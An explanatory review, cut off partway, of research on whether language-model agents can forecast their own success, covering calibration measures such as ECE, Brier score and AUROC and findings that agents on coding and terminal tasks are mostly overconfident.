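# Can language-model agents predict whether their own actions will succeed?

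## What does it mean for an agent to know whether it will succeed?

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model works towards a goal by choosing actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the result of each action before choosing the next. People use agents to repair software, operate computers and handle customers' requests, and a single job can take dozens of steps with nobody watching. Agents fail at some of these jobs, and the failure is not always obvious. Researchers have therefore started to ask agents for a success forecast, meaning the probability an agent states that its attempt will succeed, and to compare these forecasts with the outcomes. Good forecasts would help users decide which jobs to give an agent and which results to check.

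Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, gathered 120 papers on uncertainty in language models. Hardly any papers about agents dated from before 2024, but the number rose steeply through 2025 and 2026. Most of the older work dealt with single answers to single questions, and agent researchers took their definitions and measures from it. The studies that ask agents about their own success date mostly from December 2025 to October 2026. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so each figure applies to a particular model at a particular date.

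In this research, an agent knows whether it will succeed to the extent that its forecasts match the outcomes. Comparing the two cannot show whether the forecasts come from anything like insight.

### The forecast and the information behind it

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who is considering having a coding agent fix an error in an authentication service, the part of a system that checks who is logging in. An agent given this kind of task reads the description of the error, searches the code, opens the files that look relevant, changes some lines and perhaps runs a few tests. It then submits its changes as a patch, and automated tests determine whether the patch works.

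The agent's trajectory is the full record of the attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines it in steps. At step k, the model receives a context, which holds everything so far, and writes a response Gₖ. The computer then returns a result Rₖ, such as the output of a command. The trajectory is the opening context followed by G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂ and so on. It includes the results because they affect what the model writes next, just as the model's own earlier text does.

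A success forecast is then a conditional probability:

P(the attempt succeeds | the information available so far)

The vertical bar means "given", and the condition to its right changes as the work goes on. In the engineer's case, the forecast before any work is 72%, because the issue is clear and the error message points directly to the problem. Partway through, it is 78%, because the working agent has found the cause and decided what code to add. Once the patch is finished, it rises to 92%. Another agent, told to look for flaws, estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

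That one failure does not show that any of the four numbers was wrong. When forecasts are accurate, 28% of jobs forecast at 72% fail, as do 8% of those forecast at 92%. Only a large set of tasks can show whether an agent's forecasts are too high, so every measure described below is an average over many tasks.

Researchers name forecasts by when they ask for them. For an in-advance forecast, Kaddour and colleagues let the agent read the task description and the code but not run or change anything. For a mid-task forecast, the agent also sees part of a trajectory, and they ask for one after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. An after-the-fact forecast is based on the finished patch. Seeing more could only help an ideal forecaster, but experiments have to show whether it helps real agents.

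It is hard to ensure that a model forecasts its success before attempting a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for forecasts on 1,140 short Python exercises. A reasoning model, which writes a long hidden train of thought before it replies, can solve such an exercise there before stating its forecast. So for these exercises they used only models without such reasoning, or turned the reasoning off, and used reasoning models only for multi-step tasks. The ban on running code in the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues serves a similar purpose, because an agent that could try out a repair might base its forecast on its own half-finished solution.

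A success forecast has to be about the attempt as a whole, because multiplying an agent's forecasts for each step can give the wrong answer even when every step forecast is right. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step example. Suppose each step succeeds half the time, so the right forecast for each is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. If one coin toss decides both steps, and both succeed on heads and fail on tails, the attempt succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the attempt never succeeds. Real agents also sometimes notice a failed step and repair it, and the failure is then weak evidence about the outcome.

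### From "I know" to "I succeed"

The idea of getting a model to predict its own performance owes much to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied models that answered questions but took no actions. They introduced P(IK), short for "probability that I know", which is the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. They distinguished this from P(True), the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct.

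To find the true value of P(IK), the researchers had the model answer each question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and took the fraction of answers that were correct, so 20 correct answers meant a true P(IK) of two thirds. They then trained the model to predict this value from the question alone. After training on trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on new trivia questions, meaning its predicted probabilities matched how often it answered correctly. On other kinds of task, the predictions still separated easy questions from hard ones to some degree, but the probabilities were often badly off, and mostly too low.

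Their experiments also show how much such a prediction depends on the information the model is given. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of answering correctly. Adding an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the figure to 78%, although the model's training had included no questions that came with articles.

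A model that predicts its own success may only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this by comparing two models of the same size and design, trained on different text, on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was 0.46 on questions that only A got right and 0.41 on questions that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. Each model's predictions therefore reflected something specific to that model, but the gaps of five and seven percentage points are small, and general difficulty probably accounts for most of what the models had learned to predict. Such predictions could still be enough for a user deciding whether to hand over a task, but the claim that a model knows itself needs stronger evidence.

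Kaddour and colleagues carried the idea over to agents under the name P(IS), "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | information I)

A model's ability to name the capital of France depends on what it learned in training, but an agent's ability to repair a bug also depends on the code it finds, the tools and what they return, and how it reacts to surprises along the way. Under the definition, the agent that makes the forecast and the agent that does the work share the model M, but they may have different instructions and see different information. "Its own success" is therefore shorthand for the success of an agent built on the same model.

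### One attempt or many

The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how common this is on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects. They ran three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) ten times per problem in each of several set-ups, collecting 60,000 trajectories. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. With five attempts per problem, at least one succeeded for 52.9% of the problems and all five succeeded for only 15.5%, so for about 37% of the problems, five attempts would contain both a success and a failure. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words did not make the results repeatable, partly because of tiny differences in how the hardware carries out the arithmetic. Trajectories often diverged within the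 first few percent of their text and then led to quite different solutions.

"Will it succeed?" can mean two things, and *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a kind of calibration for each. Response calibration compares a forecast with the correctness of one particular answer. Capability calibration compares it with the model's success rate over all the answers it might give to that question, written μ. The experiments use ordinary questions rather than agents, but the distinction carries over directly, with one trajectory taking the place of one answer.

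A little algebra ties the two together. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is μ, it states the forecast s, and a researcher runs the task once and takes the squared difference between s and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). On average over many such runs, that squared difference is

(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The term (s − μ)² is the agent's error about its own ability, and μ(1 − μ) is the variance of the outcome, which no forecast can remove. An agent that has a success rate of 0.6 and states 0.6 has made no error about its ability, but its average penalty when scored on a single run is still 0.24. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, averaged over a set of questions, the score against the success rate equals the expected score against single answers minus the average variance. In one of their experiments, questions to which a single sampled answer was wrong had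 success rates spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

The right target for judging a forecast depends on when the forecast is made. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that reason before answering. Before the reasoning starts, only the question is known, so the forecast should be judged against the model's success rate over repeated attempts. Once the answer exists, the forecast should be judged against whether that answer is correct. By the same logic, an agent's forecast before starting a task is about its success rate, and its forecast after finishing is about the one patch it produced. A mid-task forecast falls in between, because it covers all the ways the half-finished attempt might still go.

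Measuring an agent's success rate on a task requires repeated runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates the rate as the number of successes divided by the number of runs, so a researcher only has to decide how many runs are practical. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question, which keeps the standard error at or below 0.05. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a study of question answering, used 20. One attempt by a coding agent can take 15 minutes, and most researchers, according to Bjarnason and colleagues, run an agent only once per task. Scores for agents' advance forecasts therefore usually depend partly on luck, even for a perfect forecaster.

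### Measuring the forecasts

Suppose an agent attempts n tasks. For task i it states the forecast pᵢ, and the outcome yᵢ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The base rate is the share of tasks it completes. The simplest measure of error is overconfidence:

overconfidence = average of the pᵢ − average of the yᵢ

An agent that predicts a 70% chance of success on average but succeeds at 40% of its tasks has an overconfidence of 0.30. A negative value means the agent underestimates its success rate. The measure compares two averages, so it can miss errors that cancel out, as when an agent overestimates its chances on hard tasks and underestimates them on easy ones.

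Calibration is a stricter demand. An agent is calibrated if, among all tasks to which it gives a forecast of 70%, about 70% succeed, and likewise for every other value. To put a number on the departure from this, researchers sort the forecasts into bins of similar size, say 0.6 to 0.7, and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average forecast in the bin|

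The ideal ECE is zero, but the result depends on how the researcher draws the bins, a weakness that Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts in each, while others use bins of equal width. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method scores best, so small differences in ECE between studies mean little.

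The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × sum over all tasks of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the formula in the previous part, the variance μ(1 − μ) does not depend on the forecast, so an agent gets its best average score only by stating the true probability. Statisticians like this property, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule and also makes it usable as a reward in training.

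A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate. An agent that knows nothing about individual tasks can score b(1 − b) by always stating the base rate b. This is 0.25 when the base rate is 50%, so a score of 0.20 shows some skill. When the base rate is 20%, it is 0.16, so a score of 0.20 is worse than always stating the base rate.

None of these measures isolates the thing a user may care about most, which is whether the agent can tell the tasks it will complete from the tasks it will not. The name for this is discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The name comes from a way of plotting the results, but there is a plainer definition. Pick one task that succeeded and one that failed, both at random:

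AUROC = P(the success had the higher forecast), with ties counting as one half

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A value well below 0.5 would mean that the agent systematically gives higher forecasts to its failures than to its successes. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so an agent that states 0.02 for every failure and 0.03 for every success has a perfect AUROC.

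### Ten tasks and three agents

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Three agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed at four. Agent A predicts a 0.8 probability of success on every task. Agent B predicts 0.4 on every task. Agent C predicts 0.9 on the four tasks it completes and 0.6 on the six it fails.

| Agent | Forecast on the 4 successes | Forecast on the 6 failures | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
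|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 1 |

All ten of A's forecasts fall into one bin, where the average forecast is 0.8 and the success rate is 0.4, so A's ECE is 0.40. A's Brier score is (4 × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.40. Every success has the same forecast as every failure, so A's AUROC is 0.5.

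B has the same single bin, but its forecast equals the success rate, so its ECE is zero, the best possible score. Its Brier score is (4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.24, which equals b(1 − b) for a base rate of b = 0.4. However, B's forecasts don't help identify which six tasks will fail, because they are the same for every task.

C's forecasts fall into two bins. All four tasks forecast at 0.9 succeed, a gap of 0.1, and all six forecast at 0.6 fail, a gap of 0.6. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the tasks gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40, the same as A's. Putting all ten forecasts in one wide bin would lower C's ECE to 0.32 without changing any forecast. C's Brier score is (4 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.22, only slightly better than B's. But in all 24 pairs of a success and a failure, C gives the success the higher forecast.

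So A and C tie on ECE, and B and C nearly tie on the Brier score, while C is the only one of the three whose forecasts contain any information about particular tasks. A decomposition of the Brier score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 makes the difference visible:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

Resolution is how much success rates differ between tasks with different forecasts. For B, the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24. For C, it is 0.22 − 0.24 + 0.24, so C is badly miscalibrated but has the highest possible resolution on these ten tasks.

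Miscalibration like C's is easy to correct. Recalibration uses a fixed map to replace each stated probability with the past success rate at that probability. The map changes C's 0.9 to 1 and its 0.6 to 0, which reduces both the ECE and the Brier score to zero. It changes A's 0.8 to 0.4, making A's predictions the same as B's, and leaves B's unchanged. No map can improve A or B further, because each gives all ten tasks the same probability, and any map would still do so.

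In practice, researchers use smoother maps. Platt scaling replaces the stated probability p with 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·p + b))), an S-shaped curve whose constants a and b are fitted to known outcomes. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the forecast by a constant, and Kadavath and colleagues used it to largely fix the calibration of a model that training on human feedback had made badly overconfident. As long as the Platt curve rises, none of these methods can rank a task with a lower forecast above one with a higher forecast, so none can create discrimination. In one real case, Kaddour and colleagues report that Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts about finished patches from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC before scaling was 0.58, not far above chance.

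The map above corrected C's forecasts using the outcomes of the same ten tasks, which nobody can do in real use. A researcher has to fit the map on earlier tasks and hope that the new ones resemble them. Lin and colleagues add that late steps in a single trajectory may differ so much from early ones that a map fitted to early forecasts does not suit later ones.

If each of the ten tasks had a 40% chance of success, and luck alone determined which four succeeded, then B's forecasts would be the best possible in advance, and C's perfect ranking would be a fluke. We need repeated runs of each task to tell whether an agent missed real differences in its chances of success or there were none to find.

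### Ways to obtain a forecast

The simplest way to get a forecast from an agent is to ask for one. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tells the model to reply with only a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. A language model also assigns a probability to each token, or small unit of text, that it writes. Researchers with access to these probabilities can treat low ones as a sign of doubt. Another method is to run the agent several times and measure how far the attempts agree, on the theory that a competent model will act in much the same way each time. If researchers can inspect the model's internal activity, they can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to make a forecast from it.

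Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared three methods of forecasting success for agents that use tools, many of them in simulated customer service. They tested five models, including gpt-4o-mini, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3, on four sets of tasks, and made the forecasts after each trajectory was complete. When they used the best variant of each method for each model and task set, the average AUROC was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for asking the model to assess its own trajectory, and 0.71 for agreement between the actions of repeated runs. The margins of error are wide because each set had only 50 to 200 tasks, and picking the best variant afterwards favors methods with more variants.

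Confidence scores based on token probabilities can vary widely with how the probabilities from dozens of steps are combined. For Qwen3.5-9B on telephone-support tasks, averaging over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, and using the first turn alone gave 0.23. Agreement between attempts can also mislead, because attempts can agree on the wrong thing. When gpt-4o-mini succeeded at only 11% of the same support tasks, most comparisons were between two failures, and the AUROC of one agreement measure fell to 0.34. It is also hard to tell whether two attempts agree. Different database queries may return the same result, as Lin and colleagues point out, and the same request may return different results after the system changes.

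Most agent studies have the agent state its chance of success as a number, largely for practical reasons. Many agents run on commercial models whose owners let outsiders see only the text, which rules out probes and often token probabilities. Measuring agreement requires extra full attempts (Bouchard and Chauhan ran three per task), and each may take many minutes, whereas asking a question takes one more pass over the transcript. The stated number is a probability for the whole attempt, so researchers can compare it directly with the base rate. They can also ask for it before the work starts, when there is no trajectory to examine.

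Asking a model how likely it is to succeed works much better for some models than for others. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's stated numbers had a Brier score of 0.47 against its measured success rates, worse than the 0.31 that random numbers would get. The stated numbers from gpt-oss-20b scored 0.19, and across the study's seven question sets they were the best method for that model, or close to it, once recalibrated. The question also differs between studies. Kaddour and colleagues ask for a figure from 0 to 100. Bouchard and Chauhan ask whether the attempt succeeded and how likely that verdict is to be right, so a "no" with 0.8 confidence becomes a forecast of 0.2. Oh, Park and colleagues ask about the current response or action, then score the answers against the outcome of the whole task. A model produces its stated number in the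 same way as the rest of its text. These numbers tend to be high and round, and even when they are calibrated on average, they may not reflect what the model's internal activity would reveal about a particular case.

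## How accurate are agents' forecasts before they start?

A forecast made before the work starts could spare a user an entire failed attempt, but it rests on the least evidence, because the agent has read only a description of the task and perhaps some files and hasn't yet run into any problems. In tests on short coding exercises and on longer tasks in a computer terminal, every model overestimated how often it would succeed. In the terminal tests, the error ranged from 13 to 41 percentage points. Much of that variation seems to come from how good the models are at the tasks, and less from how well they forecast.

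### Short Python exercises

The simplest test is the first experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, where each task takes a single step. Its 1,140 exercises come from BigCodeBench, which gives a model the first line of a Python function, a description of what the function should do and return, and an example of its use. Barkan and colleagues showed a model each exercise and asked how likely it was to solve it in a single attempt, telling it not to write a solution yet. The instructions warned that failing after a forecast of success would be a very serious mistake, to encourage careful forecasts without telling the model to lower them. Separately, they asked the same model to write the function and checked whether it worked.

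The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Within each family, the researchers ranked the models by general capability, measured by their average score on four sets of coding and academic questions.

All the models were overconfident. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability, while the Llama and GPT models showed no trend. Most models were better than chance at separating the exercises they could solve from those they could not, as measured by AUROC, but only the Claude models seemed to improve at this as they became more capable. They started low, though, and most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Claude trend rests on a handful of models, so it is modest evidence that self-prediction can improve with general ability. The Llama and GPT results suggest that it doesn't always, so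 a user can't assume that a newer model will predict its own success more accurately.

A forecaster can also get an AUROC above chance without knowing its own strengths. For a later experiment, Barkan and colleagues identified the exercises on which all the models tested so far had the same outcome. Every model solved 271 of the 1,140 and every model failed 193, so for about 41% of the exercises, it made no difference which model was trying. A forecaster that could only recognize hard-looking problems would put most of these in the right order. Kadavath and colleagues ran into the same issue with questions and answers.

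To keep reasoning models from solving an exercise before forecasting, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero for Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 and GPT-5.1. They had little choice, but the results describe these models in a mode that few people would pick for a hard problem, and the researchers call the exclusion of hidden reasoning a significant limitation. It may also have made the forecasts worse. The prompt asked the model to consider its chances very carefully but allowed it to reply only with a percentage, so a model without hidden reasoning could not write out its reasoning first. A few hundred words about what could go wrong might have led to more accurate forecasts.

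### Tasks in a terminal

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested forecasts on work closer to what agents do in practice, using tasks done in a terminal, a text window where a user types commands. The tasks include configuring systems, processing data and repairing software. They came from two sets, TBLite, with 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89.

The researchers compared two small models with a large one. Qwen3.5-9B has nine billion parameters, few enough to run on a consumer device. Tmax-9B is the same model after further training on terminal tasks. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and is among the strongest models whose weights anyone can download. Before each task, the model saw only the task description and forecast its chance of success as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers asked for this forecast five times and averaged the replies.

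Each model then made 32 separate attempts at each task. The standard error of a task's success rate is therefore at most about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to tell with some confidence when a forecast for a particular task was wrong.

| Task set | Model | Success rate | Average forecast | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
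| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

The average forecasts in the table are each model's success rate plus the overconfidence that Suvarna and colleagues report. On TBLite, the average forecasts lie within nine points of each other, while the success rates differ by 31. Qwen3.5-9B is the worst forecaster largely because it has the lowest success rate but its average forecast is similar to the others'. Further training it into Tmax-9B raised the success rate on TBLite by 13 points and lowered the average forecast by about three, so there is no evidence that the weaker model recognized it was weaker.

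The models' average forecasts fell almost as much as their success rates on the harder task set. From TBLite to Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2's success rate fell by about 10 points and its average forecast by about 8. The corresponding falls were 24 and 22 points for Tmax-9B, and 20 and 17 for Qwen3.5-9B. Subtracting each model's overconfidence on TBLite from its forecasts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would have brought its average forecast within two or three points of its success rate. That is surprisingly accurate for such a crude correction, but two sets of similar tasks are limited evidence, and the correction fixes only the average.

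On individual tasks in TBLite, all three models forecast worse than if they had ignored the task description and always stated their own overall success rate. The Brier score was 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and about 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B, while the constant forecast would have scored 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively. Part of the gap arises because the forecasts were too high on average. The mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so lowering every forecast by the model's average overconfidence would reduce the score by the square of that amount, which is 0.38², or 0.14, for Qwen3.5-9B. After this adjustment the three scores would be roughly 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, about the same as the constant forecast's. The forecasts might still rank the tasks to some degree, because a model whose forecasts are too spread out can have a poor Brier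 score and a decent AUROC. Suvarna and colleagues measured only overconfidence and Brier scores, which don't show how well the forecasts rank tasks.

An agent's forecast for a single task can be badly wrong. On token-auth-websocket, a task from Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 9% would have had about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. GLM-5.2 also forecast 88% for this task, and it succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%. Identical forecasts with such different results are what one would expect if both models were judging how difficult the task looks. On another task, mlflow-register, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts. The researchers chose these two tasks as illustrations, so these examples don't show how often such results occur.

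The models may also have been forecasting whether they could solve a task at all, rather than how likely they were to solve it in a single attempt. The prompt asked for the probability of completing the task and did not mention how many attempts the model would get. Given 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 solved 92% of the TBLite tasks at least once, Tmax-9B 84% and Qwen3.5-9B 85%. Their average forecasts of 86%, 77% and 80% are much closer to these figures than to their single-attempt success rates. This explanation is tentative, because the choice of 32 attempts is arbitrary and the forecasts in the Python experiment were too high even though that prompt specified a single attempt.

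An agent's success also depends on the software around the model, which the forecasts could not take into account. Qwen3.5-9B completed about 43% of the TBLite tasks with the agent software that Suvarna and colleagues used for their main experiments, but only 25% with OpenHands, another popular package. The forecasting prompt contained only the task, so an average forecast of 80% would have been about 55 points too high for an agent running on OpenHands. It seems a little unfair to blame the model for this error. Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, let their agents read the code before forecasting.

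Neither experiment covers the strongest models of late 2026. GLM-5.2 completed an average of 62% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks per attempt, while the best systems on the public leaderboard had reached 87.4% by October 2026. Suvarna and colleagues call for tests on more frontier models. A system that succeeds 87% of the time can be overconfident by at most 13 points, even if it forecasts certain success on every task. If the best systems showed only a small gap between forecast and actual success on this benchmark, as the pattern in the table might suggest, that would be weak evidence of self-knowledge. A useful test would need tasks that the strongest models fail fairly often.

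### Predicting effort

An agent might also predict how much work a task will take. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2, to predict how many tokens they would use on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could look through the code and run preliminary commands, but had to give its estimate without attempting the repair. It estimated input tokens, which the model reads, separately from output tokens, which it writes. The researchers had also run each agent four times on every problem, so they knew how many tokens it actually used.

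The highest correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, for the output tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear fit to those predictions accounts for about 15% of the variation between problems. Input tokens were harder to predict for every model except Kimi-K2, which reached 0.38. The correlations improved from one generation of Claude Sonnet to the next, in line with the Claude trend on Python exercises.

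All eight models predicted too few tokens. Their estimates of input tokens stayed low even when the actual count was in the millions, and the bias remained when the researchers removed a worked example from the prompt. This resembles overconfidence about success, because the agents expected the work to go more smoothly than it did. The two errors may be related, since the problems that used more tokens also had lower success rates. But Bai and colleagues did not ask the agents to predict success, so we can't tell whether an agent that underestimates the work on a problem also overestimates its chances of solving it.

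Making the prediction also uses tokens. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice the cost of the task, and their predictions were still not the best. An estimate that costs more than the task has little practical use. An agent that investigates for that long has also arguably started the task, so it is hard to call its estimate a prediction made in advance.

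Some of the error is unavoidable, because the same agent's usage varies between runs of the same task. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs of one task differed by a factor of 30.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares the token-use predictions of a separate statistical model, trained on records of completed runs, with those of the agents themselves and three other methods. The comparison covered six agent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and four sets of tasks. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the trained forecaster's predictions at the start of a task were off by 144,000 tokens on average, and the agent's own were off by 152,000. Across all 24 combinations of agent model and task set, the trained forecaster's error at the start was on average 2.2% larger than that of the best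 rival method, and it was less accurate than that rival in 15 of them.

The comparison favors the rivals, because the best of the four was picked after the results were known. The best rival was also not always the agent itself. Even so, a forecaster that had learned from past runs did little or no better than the best rival at the start. During the run, when it could update after each call to the model, its error was on average 27.8% smaller than the best rival's. This suggests that a task's description contains little information about how long the work will take. If the same holds for success, some of the weakness of forecasts made in advance comes from this lack of information, and a better forecaster would not remove it.

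Ouyang and colleagues found a clearer difference between the agents and the trained forecaster in the ranges they gave. A 90% range should contain the true figure nine times out of ten. At the start of a task, the agents' ranges contained it 52.7% of the time and the trained forecaster's 82.0%. The agents' best guesses were about as good as the forecaster's, but the agents were far too sure of them.

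### Comparison with people

People tend to overestimate themselves too, so the agents' errors might not be unusual. Barkan and colleagues had no human forecasters to compare them with, and point out that recruiting people for long coding tasks would be very expensive. The nearest evidence comes from a psychology paper, *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), which compared people with chatbots on football results, Academy Award winners, trivia questions and a game of guessing what a drawing shows.

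In the drawing game, 164 people guessed five practice sketches, learned the answers, and then predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played the same game 30 times in May and June 2024. People predicted 13.1 on average and got 12.4. ChatGPT-4 predicted 13.2 and got 12.5, so it was as overconfident as they were, by a little under four percentage points. Gemini predicted 10.0 and got 0.9, an error of about 45 points, even though it had probably done badly in the practice round, judging by its later score.

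ChatGPT-4's individual predictions were off by 1.5 sketches on average, compared with about 3 for people's. The comparison somewhat favors ChatGPT-4, because its 30 sessions were games by much the same player, whereas the people differed in skill and in how highly they rated their own skill. After the game, people's average estimate of their score fell slightly to 12.9, which was closer to their actual average, while ChatGPT-4's rose to 16.1.

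Cash and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating on each sketch. The AUROC was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT-4 and 0.74 for Gemini. Barkan and colleagues consider the AUROCs from this research comparable to their own on code. But players in the drawing game rated each guess after making it, when they already knew whether an answer had come to mind easily, so the AUROCs don't measure how well anyone could have identified the hard sketches beforehand. People and ChatGPT-4 were also confident about the same words, with a correlation of 0.88 between their average ratings. This is consistent with the idea that much of what looks like self-knowledge is a sense of what everybody finds difficult.

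I doubt that the similarity between people and ChatGPT-4 carries over to agents.

 

A sketch takes 15 seconds, and a trivia question takes one answer from memory. Neither involves tools, and no early mistake can spoil later steps. Most people have played such games before and have some idea how good they are, and the drawing game gave them a practice round with feedback. An agent about to repair software gets no practice round, and its success depends on files it may not have opened and dozens of choices it has yet to make. A fairer comparison would have programmers forecast their own success on the same repairs. Barkan and colleagues add that recruiting from the small minority of people who are well calibrated might be most informative.

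Human ratings of a task's difficulty also only weakly predict how many tokens an agent will use on it. Experts have sorted the SWE-bench Verified problems by how long a professional developer would need to solve them. Bai and colleagues compared these ratings with the tokens that agents used and found a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. On 6.7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than they did on the average problem rated at over an hour.

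## Do the forecasts improve during and after the work?

As an agent works on a task, it learns which files the problem involves, whether its first commands worked and, at the end, what its solution looks like. A good forecaster would use this evidence to raise its forecast for attempts that are going well and lower it for attempts in trouble. In the two main studies of coding agents, most models did little of this. Average forecasts rose during the work for many models in one study and fell in the other, and the changes predicted poorly which attempts would succeed. Agents that researched questions on the web made much better forecasts, but only after they had finished.

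### Forecasts from the working agent

The third experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* used 499 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, which was more than it usually needed. After every call, the researchers told the agent how many calls it had used and asked how likely it was to fix the problem with the calls it had left. After it submitted its repair, they asked how likely the finished edits were to work. Each agent gave its forecasts in the same conversation in which it did the work. The researchers told it that they would judge it on the accuracy of its forecasts, not on whether the repair worked, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

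All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agents got to know each problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for just four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 without reasoning, and o1. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

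The Sonnet models' AUROC rose during the first steps and then fell below its starting value. The models quickly became more confident on the problems they went on to solve, which raised the AUROC. But their confidence on the problems they went on to fail also rose a little with each call, until much of the difference had gone. The handling of early submissions may have made the late decline look steeper. When an agent submitted early, its last forecast was carried forward, so the AUROC at step 60 compares new forecasts from attempts that were still running with old ones from attempts that had ended long before. If a model gains a little confidence with every call, its confidence on a long attempt will gradually catch up with its final forecast on a short one.

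The AUROC of several Sonnet models then improved significantly when the researchers asked about the submitted edits. Perhaps a model checks its repair when asked about the finished work, but when asked about its chances with the remaining calls, it can always hope to fix problems later.

### Forecasts from a second copy of the model

Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent make the forecasts, using the same model as the agent that did the work. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which a repair changes an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22 and Claude Opus 4.5 27.

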